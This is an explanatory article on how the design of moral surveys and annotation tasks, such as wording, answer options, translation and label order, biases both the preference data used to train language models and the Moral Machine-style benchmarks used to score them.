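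On average across countries, 81% of people accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Push. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

The researchers then plotted the gaps between cases against each country's sample size. If people everywhere agree, small samples will scatter widely by chance and large ones will settle near the same value. The gap between Switch and Loop fit this pattern, with differences between countries fading as samples grew. But for the gap between Loop and Push, countries with larger samples varied more. Chance cannot explain this, and Awad and colleagues attribute it to strong cultural influences on how people judge Push. However, the effects of a poor translation or an unusual group of visitors would also persist in a larger sample.

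Comparisons of a few countries can easily mislead. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) compared Russians with Americans, Canadians and Britons in a web study of 659 people, and found that the Russians accepted sacrifice less often in all three kinds of case. According to the 42-country study, a larger survey did not reproduce the gap between Russians and Americans, though Chinese participants in it accepted sacrifice less often than either group. Comparing only the United States with China and Japan also exaggerates the difference between East and West, because the United States is among the Western countries most willing to accept sacrifice, while China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones.

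In the 42-country study, Awad and colleagues explain the remaining variation mainly by relational mobility, which is how easily people can form new relationships. Across 23 countries, it correlated at 0.67 with accepting the sacrifice in Switch. Earlier experiments had found that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, and seeming untrustworthy does more harm in a society where friends are hard to replace. Awad and colleagues note that this pressure could change what people believe, or only what they are willing to express. If it changes only what they express, the survey has recorded a difference in candour rather than morals.

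### Does a question measure the same thing everywhere?

Comparing countries requires measurement invariance, the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group compared. In the notation used earlier, each country's log-odds are the sum of a preference u and a design effect d. The difference between two countries is then

(u₁ + d₁) − (u₂ + d₂) = (u₁ − u₂) + (d₁ − d₂)

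The design's effect cancels out if it is the same in both countries. Otherwise, the second bracket looks like a moral difference. For example, the missing "treat equally" option may distort the gender results everywhere, but it distorts the comparison between two countries only if people who would have chosen that option are more common in one of them, or vote differently in each when forced to choose.

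Translation is an obvious way for a design effect to differ between countries. Bilingual native speakers translated the Moral Machine into nine languages and then back into English as a check. Awad and colleagues still suspected that language had shaped the clusters, because France was in the same cluster as several of its former colonies, so they repeated the analysis using only the dilemmas in which people had not opened the written description. The clusters stayed the same, apart from small changes that mainly involved the French-speaking countries. Spain also fell in the Western cluster, next to Portugal, rather than with Spanish-speaking Latin America.

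This is good evidence that the written descriptions did not create the clusters, but it does not show whether people everywhere recognise the drawing of a homeless person or an executive. The site was also available only in English until November 2016, and the ten languages it eventually offered did not include Turkish, Persian or Indonesian, so many visitors must have used a second language.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, took more care over language. They ran their study at 140 laboratories in 45 countries and grouped the countries into the Moral Machine's three clusters. The teams translated each text, translated it back, tested it on two people outside academia, and adapted it to local participants. They excluded non-native speakers from the main analysis because using a foreign language can change moral judgments.

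The 27,502 people who finished the survey each judged one trolley case and a similar case about a speedboat. They rated from 1 to 9 how acceptable it was to sacrifice one person. In all three clusters, people objected more when the sacrifice required personal force, such as pushing someone with a pole. In the trolley version, personal force lowered the average rating by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western.

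The second question was whether personal force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. The evidence for this was strong in the Western cluster and inconclusive in the other two. It would be easy to report this as a cultural difference, but the measurements were not equally good:

| Trolley version | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the final analysis of the second question | 323 | 690 | 2,971 |
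| People who found the material confusing | 19.4% | 12.3% | 9.4% |

Bago and colleagues had planned for 1,800 people per cluster. Their exclusion rules, which covered confusion, carelessness and familiarity with trolley problems, removed 81% of all participants from the main analysis. When they included everyone, the Eastern cluster also showed strong evidence of the effect in the trolley version, though not in the speedboat version. They suggest that people outside the West may have struggled with some of the speedboat texts, which the original experimenters wrote for Americans.

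Different rates of confusion can look like a moral difference between countries. Suppose the true AMCE for age is 0.50 in two countries, and everyone who is confused clicks at random. If 9.4% of people are confused in the first country and 19.4% in the second, the measured AMCEs are 0.45 and 0.40. An analyst would conclude that people in the second country care less about the young.

The Moral Machine data give some reason to doubt that confusion explains the clusters. Confusion would weaken every preference in the same proportion, so countries with a weak preference for the young should also have a weak preference for humans over pets. Across the 130 countries, the correlation between these two preferences is 0.004. The preference for the young correlates with the preference for saving more lives (0.65), but most other pairs of preferences are only weakly related. The clusters also have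 very similar preferences on lawfulness, although confusion should have made them differ.

Response styles are habits of answering that have nothing to do with the question, such as favouring the ends of a scale. If people in one country rate everything a point higher, their average acceptance of sacrifice looks higher too. Bago and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they compare people in the same cluster who rated different cases, so a constant shift cancels out. A habit of using more of the scale would not cancel out, because it widens the gaps between ratings. The Moral Machine avoids these scale effects by offering only two options, but people can still choose the answer that seems more respectable.

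This helps to explain why the ranking of the trolley cases varies less between countries than the level of acceptance. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* summarises the research as showing that the ranking appears to be universal, while the share of people who accept a sacrifice varies between countries. The ranking depends only on differences between cases within a country, so any artifact that affects all the cases equally leaves it unchanged.

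Even sincere answers can measure different things in different countries. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews a model that separates three influences on such judgments: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. Someone who refuses to push may care strongly about the rule against killing, or may dislike intervening in anything. If the first motive is more common in one country and the second in another, the two countries could score the same on a trolley problem while holding different values.

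Unequal internet access affects who answers an online survey. Moral Machine users in countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing high-status characters. This could reflect national attitudes, but Awad and colleagues suggest that high-status people may be over-represented among the site's visitors, especially in unequal countries. The correlation would then come partly from high-status users favouring people like themselves. People whom an online survey would probably miss can also hold different views. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good over moral rules.

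### One model for the world or one for each country?

Anyone training a model on pooled answers must decide how much each country counts. Noothigattu and colleagues gave every visitor equal weight, so a country's influence depended on how many of its people visited the site. Awad and colleagues discuss two alternatives. Weighting countries equally would give Luxembourg the same influence as far larger countries, while weighting them by population would favour countries such as China and India. They consider all three choices justifiable and open to criticism.

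Pooling does little harm where countries lean in the same direction, as they do on nearly all of the nine dimensions. It matters more when two considerations conflict. Suppose a car must hit either an executive who is jaywalking or a homeless person who is crossing legally. The worldwide AMCEs for status and lawfulness are both 0.35, or 0.73 in log-odds, so a simple model that adds the two effects predicts an even split. But the country AMCEs for status run from about 0.2 to 0.5. If lawfulness stays at 0.35, the same model predicts that 42% of people would spare the executive at the lower end and 59% at the upper end. The pooled model would not capture this disagreement. Where a few countries differ sharply from the rest, averaging can also give them less than proportional influence, as Feffer and colleagues showed for minorities in general.

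Training a separate model for each country keeps the disagreement between countries but also the errors in the data. Some of the extreme values for status probably come from small samples. A developer who trusted them could give cars in two neighbouring countries opposite rules because of a few clicks. The models would also learn any differences in translation, comprehension or internet access as if they were national values.

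Partial pooling, described earlier for small cells of respondents, offers a compromise for the sampling errors. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) applies the idea to individuals within a group, and it works for countries within the world too. Suppose the true gender AMCEs of countries vary around 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a country with 100 respondents has a measured value of 0.26. Its standard error is 0.07, so the weight on the country's own data is

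0.05² / (0.05² + 0.07²) = 0.34

and the estimate is 0.12 + 0.34 × 0.14 = 0.17. With 10,000 respondents, the standard error falls to 0.007 and the estimate is almost exactly 0.26. This protects a model from chance results in small countries. It does not correct a bad translation, and the more people answer the badly translated question, the more the model will trust their answers.

Chatbot developers face the same choice with much less data. PRISM averages only 20 participants per country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses PRISM to adapt reward models to seven countries: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The researchers left out the United States and the United Kingdom, whose views they count as the majority opinion, and several other countries with too few participants. They train a general reward model further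 on one country's preferences. One version uses all of these preferences, and another uses only those specific to the country, which the researchers select with the general model.

Starting from a general model is a form of pooling, which suits small samples. But if the selection step favours answers that the general model fails to predict, it will pick out slips and non-attitudes along with national differences, since the general model can't predict those either. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts. If Chileans and Australians asked about different subjects, their ratings could differ even if they would have agreed about every reply.

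The answers that annotators compare can also hide differences between countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that many leading language models' answers vary much less than people's preferences do. When annotators can only choose between similar answers, their choices reveal little about where their values differ, and models trained on those choices fail to learn the differences. The researchers therefore generated more varied candidate answers, and models trained on them with standard methods learned diverse preferences better. They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset in which several annotators judge answers to the same prompt and explain their choices in their own words. Researchers can compare groups on the shared prompts and use the explanations to check whether people who chose differently understood the prompt in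 the same way.

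## What happens when models are trained on data collected in different ways?

If the calculations above are right, a model will learn whatever a survey's design adds to people's answers. To test this, researchers have to collect judgments on the same items in several ways, train a model on each set, and compare the models. Sana and colleagues did this by varying the choice of annotators. Only a few experiments have varied the questions or the answer format, and most of them deal with offensive language or chatbot answers, not moral dilemmas.

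### Five ways to label 3,000 tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023). They asked 917 Americans to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. A tweet could get both labels, one or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task, which had the same tweets and definitions but arranged the questions differently. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet was labelled by three people in every version.

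The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with about 110 million parameters, separately on each version's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They tested all the models on the other 750, using labels pooled from the five versions. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct predictions among tweets with the label and the share among tweets without it. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

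| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model's accuracy, offensive | Model's accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B: hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C: offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D: hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
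| E: offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The largest gap between versions is about 0.3 in log-odds for both labels, a little less than the corrected average gap of 0.40 for wording effects. People applied both labels least often in version A. Kern and colleagues suggest that some people may have ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the labels side by side made people think harder about how the labels differ. They regretted not including a sixth version with the buttons in reverse order, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

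Question order also had an effect, though its size is uncertain. In an earlier experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The matching versions in the later study, B and C, differed by only 1.4 percentage points. In versions D and E, annotators applied each label less often when it came in the second half of the task, perhaps because they were tired.

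### Did the design reach the models?

The version clearly affected the labels, but how much it affected the models is harder to tell. Kern and colleagues compared the models' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. For hate speech, alpha was between 0.75 and 0.84 for every pair of models.

Some of this disagreement would have arisen even if the design had stayed the same. Fine-tuning involves random choices, so training twice on the same data gives slightly different models. Each version's labels also came from different people. If 40% of the population would call a certain tweet hate speech, the majority of three randomly chosen annotators will apply that label 35% of the time. Two such groups of three will reach different majority labels 46% of the time, even if everyone uses the same labeling screen.

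Kern and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged the results, which reduces the noise from training. But they did not report how much the ten runs differed, and they did not compare models trained on two separate batches of labels from the same version. Without that baseline, some or all of the differences of two or three points in accuracy could be noise.

The offensive-language models trained on versions B to E provide an indirect baseline, agreeing with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. Those figures already include both kinds of noise, so noise alone probably can't push agreement much lower. The model trained on version A agreed with the others at only 0.68 to 0.75, so the likely cause is version A's one-screen layout, which also produced the fewest offensive-language labels.

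The hate-speech results have no such pattern. The two models that agreed most (0.84) were trained on versions A and D, even though A had the lowest share of hate-speech labels and D the highest.

A model that had learned its own version's quirks should also have predicted new labels from that version best. None of the models did so consistently. They may have learned few of these quirks, but accuracy is also a poor way to detect a shift of this size. If a model predicts 33.5% where the true share is 26.8%, its average log loss (−ln P) is 0.592 instead of 0.581, but its accuracy can change only if the shift moves some predictions across the cutoff. Counting how many tweets each model flagged would have been a more sensitive test, but Kern and colleagues did not publish those counts.

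### Language models as annotators

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, separated the effects of noise and design on the same 3,000 tweets, but with language models as the labellers. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, labelled the tweets three times under each of 12 task designs. Median agreement, measured with kappa, which has the same endpoints as alpha, was 0.91 when a model repeated the same task and 0.76 when the design changed. The 0.76 is based on the most common label from three runs, which removes some noise, so if anything the gap understates the effect of design.

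Developers often use language models in place of human annotators, but tests on people would not have predicted how the design of a labeling task affects the models' labels. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points among people and raised it by 2.7 points among language models. Under comparable designs, the share of hate-speech labels varied 1.9 times as much among language models as among people. Presenting tweets in batches of six raised the share of hate-speech labels for three of the models and lowered it for the other four, so a correction that works for one model may make another worse.

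Reiter and colleagues did not train any models on these labels and list doing so as future work. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 training experiment with a current language model or reward model.

### Scores and rankings

Bansal and colleagues varied the answer format. Thirteen people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 7, one at a time, and another thirteen compared the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as a third option. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which answer in each pair had scored higher. On 500 pairs, the two formats gave different results 59.4% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, which its detailed results assign to the AI annotator.)

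The two formats picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of the pairs, mostly where the two answers were close in quality. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

People who used the same format disagreed as well. To measure this, Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with the majority view of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Under the same scoring rule, agreement between the two formats is

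40.6% + ½ × 45.0% = 63.1%

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second pools three people on each side, which should remove some random disagreement. The format probably had some effect, but much of the 59.4% may be ordinary disagreement about close pairs. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that even individual annotators sometimes contradicted themselves when they labelled the same items again in four language tasks.

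For the training experiment, the researchers needed more data than their human annotators had provided, so they used feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They trained one reward model on its scores and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new questions, each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Human judges compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the increase in the chatbot's win rate compared with picking answers at random.

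| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| By ranking pairs | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By scoring each answer | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems do better when evaluated with the kind of feedback they were trained on. The ranking results support this better than the scoring results do. With 553 questions, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point lead in the bottom row could easily be chance. The ranking model also had nearly twice as many training examples (46,500 against 24,600) and used a different training formula. The formula probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, which persisted when the researchers converted the scores into pairs before training.

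These results come from models that are long out of date, and no human feedback went into the reward models. A stronger annotator may be less affected by the format. In a smaller comparison, GPT-4's scores and rankings disagreed 50% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Kidney choices with and without a coin

The closest test on moral data uses decisions about which patient should get a kidney, collected by McElfresh and colleagues. One group could flip a coin instead of choosing, while the other had to pick a patient. In the models fitted to each person, the weights for age, drinking and dependents were similar in the two groups, but the reasoning seemed to differ. A model of indecision between two attractive options fit best for 21% of those who used the coin, but for only 1% of those who had to pick a patient.

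The missing option seems to have changed what the answers implied about how people decide, but left their priorities among patients mostly unchanged. However, each model is based on 20 answers. The researchers also recruited one group after the other instead of assigning people at random, so differences between the groups could have hidden an effect or created a false one.

When Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned their four language models on the forced choices, accuracy on held-out answers rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. With the coin option, it rose from 41–46% to 56–66%. Predicting one of three answers is harder than predicting one of two, so the lower figures do not show that the coin data are worse.

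The main comparison scores each model only on answers from its own version, so it can't show whether the two versions would lead a model to favour different patients once the coin flips are set aside. The gains in accuracy do show that a few thousand moral choices can change the behaviour of a fairly recent language model.

### How far does this carry over to moral surveys?

The same mechanism should apply to moral preference data. Beck points out in a dissertation on annotation that labelling resembles a survey, because people respond to a stimulus by choosing from fixed options. Training also penalizes a model in the same way whether the answers are about tweets or kidneys.

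The effect probably won't be the same size for moral surveys. Kern and colleagues only rearranged screens, whereas moral surveys differ in ways that change answers much more. Adding a "treat equally" option changed the most popular answer to most of Bigman and Gray's questions, and answers to the two wordings of the disease problem differed by about 2 in log-odds. Differences that large should be easier to find in a model than a gap of 0.3.

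Less visible features of a task can also affect the labels. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a group whose task elicited their lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 in the control group, though the groups were small (60 and 44 people). The kind of question annotators answer may matter even more. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan et al., 2023), cited in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), argues in its subtitle that training models to judge people "requires a modified approach to labeling data". Someone can agree that a message contains an insult without agreeing that it deserves punishment, so labels collected for the factual question may be poor predictors of answers to the moral one.

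Newer models could be more or less sensitive to survey design than BERT. A current language model has already learned many moral opinions from its training text, so a small survey may change it less, but it can also learn a pattern from fewer examples. In the experiment by Sana and colleagues, the effect of choosing different annotators grew with model size, so developers have little reason to assume that larger models are unaffected by survey design.

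### A direct test on moral data

No published experiment appears to have given randomly chosen groups different wordings and answer options for the same moral dilemmas, trained a model on each group's answers, and tested every model on every version. Such an experiment is feasible with existing methods.

Researchers could write 300 dilemmas and prepare four versions of the survey, combining a "save" or a "kill" wording with either two options or the same two plus "treat equally". They would randomly assign each participant to one version, shuffle the order of the dilemmas and the position of the options, and record both. If every dilemma received 100 answers in each version, the total would be

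300 × 100 × 4 = 120,000 answers

If each person gave 40 answers, as in the larger kidney study, that would take 3,000 people, about three times as many as Kern and colleagues recruited.

Earlier experiments lack a baseline for how much models differ through noise alone. To provide one, the researchers would randomly split the participants in each version into two halves before training, then train separate models on each half, training each one from scratch several times. Two models from the same version would then differ only through noise. That noise would be considerable, because 50 answers per dilemma in each half leave a standard error of about seven percentage points. Boerstler and colleagues used their simulated person, whose preferences never changed, for a similar purpose.

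Suppose that, on 100 dilemmas kept out of training, the typical difference between two models' predictions is 6 points within a version and 9 points between versions. If noise and design act independently, their squares add up, and the part due to design is

√(9² − 6²) = 6.7 points

Without the baseline, an analyst would attribute all 9 points to the design.

Besides accuracy, the researchers should report the share of people each model predicts will choose each option and the number of dilemmas in which the leading option changes. To compare versions with and without "treat equally", they could look at the log-odds between the other two options and report the predicted share for "treat equally" separately.

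A test of language models should also include a neutral wording that none of the training data used. A small network that receives only a list of the characters in a dilemma cannot detect the wording, so any effect of the wording ends up in its moral weights. A language model reads the question and may learn to answer "save" and "kill" versions differently, much as people do. The neutral wording would show which answer it gives when neither word is present.

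Finally, the researchers could train a reward model on each version of the data, then use each reward model to train a chatbot. If the chatbots differ more than the reward models do, optimisation has amplified the effect of the survey's design.

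## What goes wrong when survey results are used to score language models?

Survey artifacts can affect a model's evaluation as well as its training. Researchers also score finished models against survey results, so a model can lose points for lacking the survey's artifacts even if it never trained on survey answers.

### Measuring distance from people

The practice of scoring language models against the Moral Machine results goes back to *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023). Takemoto turned the site's pictures into written descriptions and gave up to 50,000 dilemmas to each of four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2). He asked the models which outcome was "better for autonomous driving" and required them to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". He then measured each model's distance from the human AMCEs. The two GPT models were closest and PaLM 2 was furthest.

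All four models are now obsolete, but the method has spread. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, applied it to 52 models, with distances from 0.6 for a version of GPT-4 to about 2.0 for two small Gemma models. In January 2026, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* extended it to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters, and found that

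distance ∝ (number of parameters)^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer to the human averages, since 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. Size accounts for about half of the variation between models. The study suggests that system designers could use this relationship to weigh computing costs against "ethical reliability", but acknowledges that nobody has tested whether a shorter distance means better moral judgment in practice.

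### What a short distance rewards

A model that ignores age has an AMCE of 0 on that dimension, where the human value is 0.49. Its total distance is therefore at least 0.49, even if it matches people perfectly on everything else. Suppose a model also ignores gender, fitness and social status, and matches the human averages on the other five dimensions. Using a rounded human value of 0.2 for fitness, its distance is

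√(0.49² + 0.12² + 0.2² + 0.35²) = 0.65

This is slightly worse than the best GPT-4 version, even though the GPT-4 models favoured women (an AMCE of about 0.4) far more strongly than people did. Nearly all of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore gender when they could choose that option, but the formula cannot credit a model for ignoring it.

Takemoto wrote in 2023 that a marked preference for women conflicts with norms of equal treatment, including the German ethics guidelines for automated driving. But the score measures only distance from the human average, and a model that ignores gender is as far from that average (0.12) as one that spares women 62% of the time (an AMCE of 0.24). Bin Ahmad and Takemoto likewise list the near-zero age preference of later GPT-3.5 versions among their "persistent deviations" from people.

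Choosing by coin flip gives an AMCE of 0 on every dimension, which results in a distance of roughly 1. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* tested models in ten languages, and three small models chose practically at random. Their distances, converted to the same scale, were between 0.96 and 1.01, shorter than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and both Llama 3 models in the same study.

In the 52-model study, GPT-4o models scored 0.9 to 1.0, hardly better than coin flips, although they nearly always saved humans over pets. People's preference for humans over pets is weaker, so the models' greater consistency made their scores worse. In the simplest version of the scaling analysis, the typical distance from people's preferences falls from about 1.4 at one billion parameters to 0.7 at a trillion. On that curve, models with fewer than about 30 billion parameters are on average further from people's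 preferences than coin flips are.

A developer who picked models by this score, or tuned one to improve it, would push the weight on age toward 0.49 and the weight on status toward 0.35. The status target is especially doubtful, because users of the Moral Machine's own sliders mostly chose equal treatment for status. The target for the number of lives is more reliable, because people gave similar answers in several formats. None of these studies tuned a model to reduce the distance, so this risk is undocumented.

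The score also leaves out models that decline to choose. Takemoto excluded every answer that did not pick a case, and dropped a larger version of Llama 2 because it almost never picked one. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* excluded all three of its Llama 2 models for the same reason. A refusal is the closest thing these tests have to the missing third option, and discarding it has much the same effect as discarding ties before training a reward model.

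### Labels, positions and a test that was not counterbalanced

Apart from problems with the human target, a model's answers can also depend on the format of the test, and this sensitivity may have nothing to do with any survey. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reran the 2023 test on Llama 2 and got almost identical results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly every preference reversed. With the new labels, the model either gave no valid answer or almost always chose (B).

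Always choosing (B) should produce no preferences, so the researchers examined the program that generated the dilemmas. Unlike the original website, it did not counterbalance the two options. In dilemmas about the number of lives, choosing Case 1 saved the larger group 75% of the time. A program that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have an AMCE of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 for saving more lives, about the same as people's. It would also appear to favour the elderly over the young by 0.51.

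Both larger studies follow the 2023 procedure, and neither describes correcting the imbalance. If the imbalance remained, part of the improvement with model size could come from larger models relying less on labels. Oh and Demberg reran the experiment with the imbalance corrected. The larger models showed clearer preferences and favored one label less, but on many dimensions their preferences differed substantially from those first reported.

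The researchers then gave four models the same balanced dilemmas in 16 formats. The changes included swapping the options, adding separators and turning the last instruction into a question. As a control, they used cases with an obvious answer, in which the car could either kill people or spare them.

| Model | Same answer in all 16 formats, dilemmas | Correct in all 16 formats, obvious cases |
|---|---|---|
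| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6% | 64.5% |

Oh and Demberg's results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the models are not capable of complex moral reasoning. The largest model's choices were fairly stable on two dimensions and close to random on gender. Oh and Demberg counted a dilemma as changed unless three versions of the prompt all produced the same answer, so random answers would count as changed 75% of the time. For the largest model, the figure was 16% for humans versus pets, 22% for more versus fewer lives, 59% for age and 70% for gender. Some changes must also come from the random sampling the models used to generate answers, but the comparison does not include a repeat of the unchanged prompt to measure how many.

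In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (November 2026) avoided sampling noise by reading the probabilities that five models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, assigned to the answers "1" and "2" before either was generated. The models had to pick the morally worse of two short descriptions, each showing a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices.

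The researchers checked whether each set of choices was transitive, meaning that a model that treats x as worse than y, and y as worse than z, also treats x as worse than z. Without transitivity, no ranking of the principles can describe the choices. In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), a single ranking fitted the more likely answer in every pair. When every answer also had to have a probability of at least 90%, only eight sets fitted, six of them from GPT-5.2.

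These choices are not random. Answers to 21 pairs can form 2²¹ patterns, and only 5,040 of those match a ranking of seven principles, so coin flips would fit a ranking about once in 400 attempts. But when the researchers showed the same pairs in reverse order, the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, changed in 26 of 30 comparisons (87%). This criterion is strict because one different answer counts as a change. If each pair independently kept its answer 95% of the time, two-thirds of the sets would still change. Some changes were much larger, though, and in one set Grok's ranking of the principles almost completely reversed.

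Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers across orders and severity levels, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, much like most people's. For three of these four, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate sets. An AMCE is also an average over many choices, so two models with the same distance from people may differ greatly in how reliably they would repeat a decision. The tested models did not use extended reasoning, and using it might make their choices more consistent.

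Earlier experiments showed that people's answers also depend on order and wording, so instability alone doesn't distinguish models from people. But because of it, researchers cannot treat a model's answer to one prompt as a neutral reading of its values. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) used the exact questions that people had answered, so that the answers could be compared directly, and ran supplementary checks for position and label effects.

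### Inaction and the word "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on the same 22 dilemmas. They looked for omission bias, a preference for inaction over action even when acting would do no more harm. When weighing the consequences conflicted with following a moral rule, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

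A second study, with 474 people, found the same omission bias in the models, along with a yes-no bias that people did not have. Most of the models leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was worded the opposite way. A third study, with 491 people for comparison, found both biases in the models' answers to everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the patterns also held across different ways of prompting the models.

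*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) presents a larger test of omission bias, with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. The first question is whether the driver will have a friend euthanise it. In the second, the friend is about to do so, and the question is whether the driver will stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die answers "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live answers "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" to both means doing nothing each time, although the outcomes are opposite.

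The main test covered eight models and a supplement added five. The table shows six of the thirteen.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

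The first column alone can mislead, because a model that answered at random would say "no" to both questions 25% of the time and "yes" to both just as often. The gap between the two columns is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a first-column rate below 25% but leans clearly toward inaction. Grok 4.3, GPT-4o and especially Gemini 2.0 Flash lean, if anything, toward action.

The test's own design also affects the results. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which a panel of simulated philosophers disagreed. On these, the eight main models said "no" to both questions 30% of the time on average, compared with 17% on a random sample from the full pool. "No" also always stands for inaction, so the test cannot distinguish an omission bias from the yes-no bias that Cheung and colleagues found. A third question, "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would help because doing nothing would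 then mean answering "yes". A model with only an omission bias would say "yes", while one with only a bias toward "no" would say "no".

Changing the prompt had large effects in both directions. Asking the eight models to reason step by step cut the average rate of double "no" answers from 30% to 14%, but raised double "yes" answers from 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the reversed situation before their final answer increased double "no" answers to 57%.

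### The same dilemmas in ten languages

*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* found that language models' answers to moral dilemmas varied by language, but no model reproduced the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters found in the Moral Machine's human data. Even Gemini 1.0 Pro, the model closest to people overall, did not match their cultural differences. The paper tested whether models' answers in Japanese, for example, resemble those of Japanese visitors to the site, as they might if models learned moral preferences from each culture's text. It used 6,500 dilemmas from the site's own generator, in the site's own translations, and randomised the order of the options.

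The comparison is rough because Spanish was the only language in the Southern cluster and Portuguese counted as Western. The share of sessions with an unusable answer also ranged from 1% in English to 38% in Arabic, so the remaining answers may not be equally representative across languages.

Llama 3 70B's results show how much the instructions matter. In the multilingual study, its answers favored saving pets over humans and fewer people over more, which put it about 2.0 away from the human averages. In the 52-model study, it was only 0.7 away, among the closest of all the models. The two studies used different prompts. The one in the multilingual study described the model as a self-driving car that had to "choose one of the two scenarios", with no question about which was better.

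A possible explanation is that the model used the number to pick the group to save, while the researchers recorded it as the group to run over. That would reverse its recorded preferences, and the strong ones were the opposite of people's. PaLM 2 had shown a similar mismatch in 2023. When asked why it had chosen to save the smaller group, it often answered that fewer people would die. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation for Llama 3, but an evaluator could do so by asking the model to name the survivors.

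### Tracing a bias to its source

A bias in a model's answers could come from its pretraining text, the example answers used in fine-tuning, preference data, or the format of the test. Format is the easiest to check. If a preference reverses when the labels change, the test has measured the model's response to the labels. A preference that stays the same across balanced labels, orders and yes-no wordings is more likely to be the model's own.

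The next step is to run the same balanced test after each stage of training. Cheung and colleagues did a version of this in their fourth study, comparing models with and without chatbot fine-tuning. They concluded that the omission and yes-no biases probably arise from that fine-tuning. This is evidence against pretraining text as the main source. But chatbot fine-tuning usually includes both example answers and preference data, so the comparison does not show which of them is responsible.

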